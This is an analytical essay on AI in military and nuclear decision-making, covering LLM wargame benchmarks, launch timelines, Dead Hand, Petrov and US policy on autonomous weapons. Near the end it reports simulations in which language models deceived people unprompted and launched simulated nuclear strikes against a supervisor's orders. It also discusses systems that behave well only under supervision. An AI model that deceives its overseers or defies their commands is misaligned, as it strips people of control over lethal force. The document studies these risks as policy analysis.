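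The largest recent test had models make single decisions instead of playing whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose to use the weapons most often, did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

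The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Two officers who consulted such a model a minute apart could easily get different advice. The language of the question can also matter. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of history and asked only for the tenth move, and some recommended a nuclear launch far less often in Japanese than in English.

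RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* objects that abstract games between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's percentages as forecasts, especially since no government has said it would let a language model choose between surrender and nuclear war. The games are more useful as tests of what a model might recommend to a person who asks for advice.

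### Tendency and speed

None of the language-model games tested the kind of speed that matters in a flash war. Payne's deadlines were set in turns, not seconds, so a model could have taken an hour over each turn without changing the game. The games measured something closer to *r*, the tendency to answer one hostile act with more. The software on the boats near the island, by contrast, had no strategy or taste for risk. It followed a few simple rules, and the exchange was over before anyone could question the rules.

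A military would have to deal with the two problems differently. It can test a model that tends to escalate, retrain it, or stop asking it for advice. But switching to a more cautious model would not make the boats safer, because their danger comes from how much they are allowed to do before a person has to approve further action. Slowing the boats down would not fix the model either, since it could still recommend escalation every morning for a week.

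Short deadlines can also make an AI adviser more aggressive while leaving people less time to question its advice. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it was about to run out of turns, so an adviser that seems restrained in tests without a deadline could give different advice in an emergency.

A fictional scenario published by NDU Press (2018), part of the US National Defense University, shows how this could happen even when people still authorise the strikes. China's leaders, expecting an American attack at any moment, approve a strike that their AI system has already planned. Seven seconds later, an American system warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. It predicts that China will respond with a similar strike but won't attack the American homeland. The prediction is correct, but millions of people die within about an hour.

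## Nuclear weapons and the pressure of minutes

The 73 seconds in that story are invented, but nuclear planners have worked against a real deadline since the late 1950s. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). America's land-based missiles sit in fixed silos whose positions Russia knows. To use them before they are destroyed, a president must give the order while Russian warheads are still in flight. Analysts call this option launch on warning.

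The idea of launching missiles on warning of an attack is almost as old as the missiles. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, raised it in mid-1959. He pointed out that if sensors could detect a Soviet launch, the United States would have time to fire its own missiles before losing them. The first warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice.

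### From launch to impact

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), described how the United States would use the 30 minutes. The group wants American missiles taken off alert, but its timeline gives the president more time than some other timelines do.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles |
| By 3 | American sensors detect them |
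| By 6 or 7 | Warning crews decide whether the alarm is genuine |
| Next | Senior commanders confer, then brief the president for no more than a minute |
| Next | The president decides, with at most 12 minutes to do so |
| Before 30 | The order reaches the crews, and the missiles leave their silos |
| 30 | The Russian warheads arrive |

If the president gets 12 of the 30 minutes, the other steps take 18. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, so the president would have no time to decide unless the crews and commanders could shorten their steps.

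Other estimates are lower. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The launch itself takes little of the time, about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. The estimates therefore probably differ mainly in how long they allow for people to confirm the attack, confer and send the order.

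In two American false alarms, the warning crews reportedly took eight minutes instead of the planned three or four to sort through confusing data, and their superiors removed them from duty for it. Four extra minutes would leave eight of the Union of Concerned Scientists' 12 minutes and none of Lewis's two or three.

AI doesn't directly shorten any of this, because it doesn't make a ballistic missile fly faster. It might even give a president an extra minute or two by detecting a launch sooner.

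### Whether the president has to decide in time

A president can also let the deadline pass. At Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, studied when the United States might need to use nuclear weapons quickly (*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, 2019). They thought this was most likely after an enemy had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, when a president would have hours or days to decide. They thought the least likely case was having to fire the silo-based missiles before an attack destroyed them.

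An American president could usually wait before firing, mainly because the United States has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Russia can't find American missile submarines on patrol, so a president who waited would still have them. Chambers and colleagues thought the pressure to fire would be high only in a massive attack on American nuclear forces, or if the president feared losing contact with those forces.

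The Union of Concerned Scientists agrees that the submarines would survive, and concludes that the United States doesn't need the option of launching on warning. It quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles in the early 1990s. He said planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead landed. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option because it makes Russia less sure that it could destroy the silos. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts the same dispute among government insiders decades earlier. Richard Garwin, a science adviser, thought launch on warning strengthened deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan official, attacked it in the Washington Post.

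If the submarines are as safe as both sides believe, the option to launch on warning adds little to deterrence, and even a small chance of launching on a false alarm is a serious risk to accept for it. But the case for giving up the option depends on the submarines staying hidden.

The time available also affects how many false alarms a military will accept. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 rulebook from the command that runs America's nuclear forces. For warnings of short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, the rules put speed ahead of certainty and accept more false reports. That makes sense if the troops only take shelter. For warnings that go to the president, the rules leave "little room for error". The regional system's operators normally have to take two separate actions to send a warning, but a site commander can reduce this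 to one in a crisis. Both kinds of warning rely on some of the same satellites, so a fault in one system could affect the other. The rules may have changed since 2011.

### How AI could add to the pressure

One way AI could make leaders feel rushed, even though missiles fly no faster, is by speeding up conventional war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz explains that a government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it won't have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Before any crisis begins, it might therefore adopt launch on warning or delegate the launch decision. But Horowitz also notes that nuclear war plans already assume the conventional war is going badly, which is a reason to doubt this effect.

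AI-assisted attacks could also threaten the systems that leaders use to command nuclear forces. Some states run conventional and nuclear forces through the same communications. An air campaign that hits a thousand targets a day could damage these shared systems without anyone intending a nuclear threat, which would be inadvertent escalation. A president who isn't sure that orders will still get through later has a reason to send them early. Chambers and colleagues note that a conventional war may also have damaged the warning sensors by the time a president needs them.

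The third way is by finding weapons that a state relies on hiding. Shanahan (2025), the former head of Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably track mobile launchers or submarines would weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate and make striking first more tempting. He thinks that even the belief that a rival is automating its nuclear decisions could be destabilizing.

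Even after finding a launcher, an attacker may fail to destroy it. A launcher driving at 40 km per hour can be 20 km away when a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square km. If the missile takes 10 minutes, that area shrinks to about 140 square km. The attacker also has to hit every launcher. With an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, the probability of destroying all of them is only 36 percent. Submarines are even harder to target, because underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate. Horowitz therefore expects an attacker to hesitate.

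A 36 percent chance of success would deter most attackers, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city. But a government that faces a 36 percent chance of losing its whole arsenal may well launch on warning. AI tracking could therefore put pressure on leaders well before it made a first strike sensible.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

American presidents delegated nuclear decisions because of time pressure long before modern AI. In May 1957 Dwight Eisenhower signed an authorization that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a further order from him, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions for it. Declassified copies show that commanders could use this authority only when there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted the United States to be able to respond even if a Soviet attack on Washington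 killed everyone entitled to give the order.

This arrangement pre-delegated authority to people, but its danger was similar to that of pre-delegating to machines. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the White House might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The arrangement nevertheless continued under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

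In October 1968, President Johnson narrowed the instructions for responding to an attack if the president was dead or missing. The earlier instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Under the new instructions, commanders could answer a small or accidental attack with a limited response and no longer had to strike both countries. They were to answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

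The United States had no missile submarines on patrol when Eisenhower first signed the authorization, but by 1968 it had a fleet of 41. A force that could survive an attack made it safer to wait for orders, although Johnson's advisers worried mainly about overreacting. It isn't publicly known whether or when the last of this authority ended. Chambers and colleagues say that a president could still delegate the decision in theory, but that the United States expects the president to approve each nuclear strike.

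### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, automated part of the decision to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). If someone had activated the system and it detected an explosion, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Rockets would then fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving forces.

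Sources disagree about how much of Perimeter was automatic. Some Soviet officers and weapons designers interviewed in the early 1990s described a system that could launch the missiles with no one involved, while others said the leadership had considered such a version and rejected it. Horowitz notes that its full deployment is also disputed. In the most common account, the system determined who had the authority to launch, but an officer still decided whether to launch. That officer would have been in a bunker cut off from Moscow, with sensors reporting nuclear explosions, and may not have felt free to refuse.

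Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the country could retaliate even if Moscow was destroyed. This is a serious argument, because Perimeter responded to explosions rather than warnings, so a false radar signal alone couldn't trigger it. But this design also meant that an accidental nuclear explosion, together with a communications failure, might give a junior officer the power to start a war.

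### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

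Petrov later said that he hadn't been sure. But he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. Soviet ground radars also hadn't confirmed the launches. They couldn't detect a missile until it had risen above the horizon, so holding off on an alarm to the leadership gave the radars more time to check.

Petrov's delay was valuable because radar data would soon help show whether the satellite warning was right. If the attack had been real, Soviet leaders would have lost several of the minutes they had to respond. If they had ordered a launch on the satellite data alone, they could not have called the missiles back when the radars showed nothing. Engineers could program a machine to wait for the radars too, but they would have to anticipate this kind of error. Petrov could draw on his knowledge of American strategy, which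 wasn't part of the warning system.

Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did, because his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Chambers and colleagues add that American officers identified every past false missile warning before a president had to make a decision, including one in 1979 from a test scenario loaded by mistake and one in 1980 from a faulty computer chip. The United States now looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar.

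AI could weaken these checks. Engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. The system might then fail on something the simulations left out. The Union of Concerned Scientists observes that false alarms are more common in a warning system's early years. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine, especially if it had been right for years.

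### Which states have most reason to automate

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take such risks depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. Suppose, for illustration, that automation raises the chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack from 98 to 99 percent for a state with submarines at sea, and from 40 to 80 percent for a state with a few missiles and a single command bunker. If both states accept the same risk of an accidental launch, the first gains very little in return.

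The United States fits this argument well. It has hidden submarines, and Horowitz describes senior American officials as far from enthusiastic about putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. The Air Force also chose to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. General Robin Rand, who then led the bomber force, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

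Russia is harder to explain. Chambers and colleagues consider its nuclear forces quite survivable, so by this argument it should be cautious. Yet Moscow built Perimeter, and Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing the nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle now called Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That is plausible, but it is a different reason from doubting its ability to retaliate.

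North Korea has much better grounds for fear. Chambers and colleagues openly discuss a war in which the United States tries to destroy as much of North Korea's arsenal as possible. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. But "automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders, and the law doesn't show that any software could carry out the strike.

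Pakistan faces a larger conventional army in India, and missiles between the two neighbours would take only minutes to arrive. Horowitz names Pakistan as another state that might be tempted to automate. But the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that Pakistan and North Korea both stored their warheads separately from their missiles. A government that does this can't launch automatically, because people would first have to put the weapons together.

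The evidence for the argument is very thin. Horowitz himself writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command. The argument also risks being circular. Outsiders can't observe a state's confidence, so an analyst could explain any decision to automate by saying that the state must have felt insecure. To test the argument, researchers would need to measure how confident a government was before it decided to automate, perhaps from its internal documents.

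Like Robert Work, Horowitz thinks autocrats may prefer machines because soldiers can disobey. Perimeter doesn't fit this motive very well, since in most accounts it gave an officer in a bunker more power than he would otherwise have had.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

A state could also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent, even if it had plenty of time to decide. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are often unconvincing because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer could give a state the same advantage, because the computer would launch regardless of the consequences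 unless someone programmed it to take them into account.

They tested this in three experiments with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

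| | 800 members of the British public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 British MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 percent either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying Putin? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

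In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. But the wording may have exaggerated the effect, because they read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase from the other two experiments. They had only 117 MPs, so they showed each one both versions of the threat, in random order.

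The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they didn't think it was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but the experiments were designed to test a different mechanism.

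*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a later article for a wider audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. That describes the first experiment better than the one with MPs. All three experiments also assumed away a large practical problem by stipulating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent would wonder whether Putin had kept a secret way to turn it off, and a leader who wanted to survive would have good reason to keep one.

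If automation makes threats more effective, a secure second-strike capability may not be enough to discourage states from automating. Russia could be sure of its ability to retaliate and still want an automated system to make its threats over Estonia more believable. Moscow can't have built Perimeter for this purpose, because it kept the system secret during the Cold War, and a government that wanted to coerce others would publicize it. Russia, unlike the other four large nuclear powers, has made no public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

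### What the Pentagon has done so far

The Pentagon seems to be in no hurry to automate nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026) reassessed the subject in June, two years after first writing about it, and found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattacks.

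Shanahan worries that intelligence analysts may use a language model to summarize reports, and that their conclusions may then reach the people who advise a president on nuclear weapons. In that case, AI would shape what the president believes about the enemy, even though no one had put it into nuclear command. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without that disclosure, a president with a few minutes to decide would have no time to find out which parts of the briefing came from AI.

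## Whether losing control in this way is a choice

Eisenhower chose to give up some control over the use of nuclear weapons when he signed an authorization that let his commanders use them without a further order under set conditions. A president whose briefing rests on an AI summary also gives up some control over the decision, but may not know that AI was involved and so may not have chosen to.

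The claim that states will lose control by choice doesn't depend on misaligned machines. In the war Lacey imagines, people lose control of the fighting even though the machines carry out their orders exactly. If leaders accept that loss of control in return for speed, better alignment wouldn't prevent it.

The argument seems sound, but it depends on how broadly "aligned" is defined. The armed boats in the 40-second exchange near the island followed their orders, yet both governments presumably wanted to avoid a war. A boat fully aligned with its government's wishes, and not only its orders, might have held its fire. But it would have had to predict whether the other side's boats would do the same, and software perfectly aligned with one government need not serve its rival's interests. The two sides could therefore still end up fighting even if each side's software were very well aligned.

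That shows leaders could lose control this way, but not that any leader would choose to.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The best documentary evidence is an AI strategy memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This looks like the trade the argument predicts, but it is unclear whether he used either "moving fast" or "alignment" in the sense that the argument depends on.

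Hegseth mentions imperfect alignment once in the memo and doesn't define it. An AI researcher would assume he meant systems that pursue the wrong aims. But elsewhere he uses "aligned" and "aligns" in the ordinary sense of fitting with a policy, so he may have meant that the department should act before all its offices and rules agree. Even the technical reading commits him to less than it seems to, because nobody has a perfectly aligned model and anyone who uses AI therefore accepts imperfect alignment.

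His "speed" is mostly speed of adoption. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy covers much more than weapons. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists seven leading projects, one of which gives chatbots to more than three million staff. Giving an accountant a chatbot a few months sooner is part of this race, but it doesn't give a machine any authority over the use of force.

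Faster adoption could still lead to faster fighting. Another of the seven projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also wants each project to report its "operational cycle-time", which for a targeting tool could mean the time between finding a target and striking it.

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by whether it is reliable. They overstate this slightly, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact". But he wants funding to depend mainly on those measures and on how much people use each system. A unit that often checked targets by hand instead of using the software would make its project look worse.

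The strategy is therefore good evidence that leaders will knowingly accept more risk to move faster. It is weaker evidence that they will hand decisions to AI, because the public text never mentions human judgment over the use of force.

### What American policy still requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, deals with human control more directly. It orders the security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that the AI is steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. American policy thus requires both alignment and control, and treats them as separate.

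However, the definition of controllability sets no time limit, so an officer who reviews a night's strikes the next morning and adjusts the software before further strikes is still monitoring outcomes and correcting them. Such delayed review may be enough for a planning tool, but not for boats that can start a war in 40 seconds. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as assuming that speed and safety can advance in parallel, so that a system need not pass every safety check before the next stage begins.

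Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued the policy in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published a new version since Trump's order.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person in the loop. It permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, provided that three senior officials approve them before development and three approve them again before fielding.

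The directive exempts supervised systems from this approval if they defend crewed ships or bases against time-critical attacks and shoot at objects such as missiles, not at people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision Congress has since passed on notification of these waivers. The review seems to have been little used at first. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one.

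The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, where machines already act fastest, and any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore may not cover software that only recommends targets, however much that software influences the officer who approves them.

Because the directive is a department policy, a later secretary can change it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of next year's defence bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the requirement. But the draft doesn't define that judgment, so a 20-second glance at a target might still meet the requirement.

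### What counts as losing control

A captain who switches on automatic missile defences has delegated a decision but may not have lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. It summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) as describing AI systems that operate outside human control. The paper instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, whether or not anyone controls the machines.

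On one account, keeping control takes four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the speed to react in time. The goals of each part must also fit the goals of the whole. Alignment covers only the last of these, so a force with perfectly aligned machines could still lose control because it can't intervene quickly enough.

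A third concept, gradual disempowerment, comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). As Chin and colleagues describe it, incentives could pull the economy, culture and states each away from human preferences, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes it among the military risks that arms control should address. In an army, it might begin when software takes over campaign planning. Staff colleges would then teach planning less, and after 20 years no officer could run a campaign without the software.

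These three ideas give different answers about the same events:

| | Is AI outside human control? | Have people lost the ability to set and reach goals? | Is this gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic gun stops a missile | No, the captain can switch it off | No, the ship survives | No |
| Two fleets' boats start fighting within 40 seconds | Yes, briefly | Yes, if both governments wanted peace | No |
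| An army can't plan without its software | No, the software follows orders | Not until the software fails or the army needs something it can't do | Yes |

The ship's gun is a problem for the claim that delegating means giving control away. A captain who insists on approving every shot and loses the ship as a result has less control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, than one who lets the gun fire on its own.

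People can also keep full authority and still not get what they want. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorized them to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI helping to spot contradictions in the evidence.

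Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels, so losing it over small matters need not mean losing it over larger ones. A captain can give up control of each shot and still control the ship. The boats are dangerous because, by giving up control of individual shots, the governments also lost control of whether they were at war. A government might knowingly accept the automatic gun, but it would hardly choose the accidental war, and it might not notice its officers forgetting how to plan.

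### Choosing under a rival's pressure

A government that delegates because it fears a rival may not feel it has much choice. In the two-state model, it can prefer human approval and still delegate, because holding back would leave it worse off. American leaders describe their position this way. Hegseth calls military AI a race, and Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

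But a government is under less time pressure than a ship's crew, which has seconds before a missile arrives. A defence secretary has months to write a strategy and can revise it later. Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. If so, it should have more freedom to wait than a country that has fallen behind. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, suggests that the faster tempo may partly reflect what the scholar Zena Assaad calls a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

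"Fabricated" is too strong if rivals really are automating, although the evidence that China is doing so is mixed. Time to think also doesn't solve the problem for a government that does worse by holding back, whether or not its rival delegates. Such a government still chooses to delegate, in the sense that it could refuse and accept the disadvantage, but it doesn't choose the outcome in which both sides have delegated and are worse off than if neither had. Replacing its leaders probably wouldn't help much, because the next ones would face the same incentives.

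### Many small steps

Sometimes there is no single decision to delegate. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to review each target, and ten software updates each cut this by 20 percent. The officer is left with

10 minutes × 0.8¹⁰ = 64 seconds

Ten officials have each approved a modest cut in decision time, perhaps in different years, but none of them approved the combined cut of almost 90 percent. Project Ploughshares warns of this kind of gradual loss of control, in which small changes to how officers frame, speed up and carry out decisions matter as much as any single handover to a machine.

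Leaders could have set a minimum decision time, though, and those who knowingly let small cuts add up are at least partly responsible for the result. Directive 3000.09 has a sensible approach to this problem for autonomous weapons. Officials compare a modified weapon with the version previously approved, so a series of small changes can together trigger a new review.

No similar rule protects the time officers spend checking targets that software recommends. Hegseth's monthly reports track how fast the department deploys systems and how long their cycles take, but not how long anyone spent checking. The claim that nobody chose the result is therefore strongest for decision-support systems, where authority can pass to the software without a formal handover. The claim is weak for automatic missile defence, because somebody has to switch it on.

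### Not knowing the price

Leaders who deliberately hand over control may misunderstand what they are giving up. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it expressly allows some weapons to pick their targets without further human input. If the official meant "in the loop" in the usual sense, someone speaking for the department was wrong about how much authority its rules allow machines.

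Even a well-informed leader would struggle to estimate the danger. By a common rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 flawless trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which at 1,000 targets a day would mean ten mistaken strikes daily. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3,000 flawless trials. An enemy will also try tricks that the trials left out. If the Pentagon installs a new model every few months, the testers have to start again each time.

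Leaders can also choose to remain ignorant of the risks. Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, among other areas. If this means fewer tests, the department is choosing to know less about its own systems, but if it means shorter waits for tests to begin, the department could end up knowing more. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered standard methods for evaluating AI and plans for a test range, which suggests more testing. A leader who funded those tests and still misjudged the risk would have made an honest mistake, while one who skipped them to save a month would have less of an excuse.

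### Why alignment still matters

Perfect alignment wouldn't stop leaders from giving authority away, but the quality of the system determines how much harm follows when they do. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes and is wrong about 1 percent of them. If an officer catches eight of the ten mistakes, removing that officer raises the number that get through from two to ten. If engineers reduce the error rate to 0.1 percent, the software makes one mistake without an officer, fewer than the two that got through when the officer checked the worse software.

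These errors make the software unreliable but not misaligned. Misalignment could be worse because the failures might not be random. A system with its own aims might behave well in tests and under supervision, then badly when nobody is checking.

Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models deceived people without being told to, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's command. The 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, are old by now, and they never controlled real weapons. But the example shows why authority and alignment have to be considered together, because a model that ignores orders could kill millions if it can launch missiles but does limited damage if it only drafts memos.

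As in the two-state model, better machines also make delegation more attractive. A government that delegates more for this reason would make fewer mistakes per strike, but it would also have fewer people able to step in when a rival's machines react unexpectedly. Engineers can't fix that shortage of people by improving the software's goals.

### A remedy for each case

The choice of remedy therefore depends on whether the people in charge knew they were giving authority away and whether the system's aims match theirs.

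| | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority given knowingly** | A captain switches missile defences to automatic. Remedy: limit where, when and against what they can fire. | In a simulation, a model with command authority launches a nuclear strike against orders. Remedy: test it before giving it authority, and keep a way to shut it off. |
| **Authority given unknowingly** | Officers in Gaza reportedly approve targets in 20 seconds. Remedy: measure the checking and set a minimum. | A staff relies on advice from a model that, unknown to it, favours escalation. Remedy: disclose the use of AI and test its advice. |

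The claim that states lose control by choice fits the captain best. Limiting the software's use would make a difference, but retraining it wouldn't, because it already does what the captain wants. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if they can't, to stop or ask an operator. Ramos would also limit these weapons by setting. He thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not on a city street where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

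The Gaza case is less clear. The officers knew how little time they were spending, but under the Israeli military's stated rules, the software had no authority to decide. Lavender belongs in the aligned column because the reports concern its mistakes, not any aims of its own. Records of how long each review took would show whether officers followed those rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the broader remedy of treating targeting software itself as a weapon system, which could bring it under the same reviews as an autonomous drone.

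Both examples of misaligned AI are hypothetical or come from simulations. An off switch does not help at first with the biased adviser, because nobody knows there is anything to switch off. Disclosure has to come before the other remedies, so Shanahan's proposal for intelligence assessments would also be useful outside nuclear planning. Once staff know which advice came from a model, they can put the same crisis to several models and to people, and see whether one of them keeps recommending force.

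A system that openly disobeys is easier to notice. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI already include a similar provision. Such a switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and the commander is willing to use it. That decision is harder if the force can no longer fight without the system.

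## Whether one state can take decisions back from machines

A commander can often restore human approval of every shot by changing one setting. But the crew also needs the skill, information and procedures to decide in time, and the force has to survive the delay while they decide. If it cannot, the setting and the crew's preparation help little. When an anti-ship missile is approaching at 900 metres per second, a captain can switch off automatic fire, but even the best crew in the navy will have no time to decide.

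The US Army tried to return control of its Patriot air defences to people after the systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. It restored human approval fairly quickly but had much more trouble preparing people to use it.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot uses radar and guided missiles against aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

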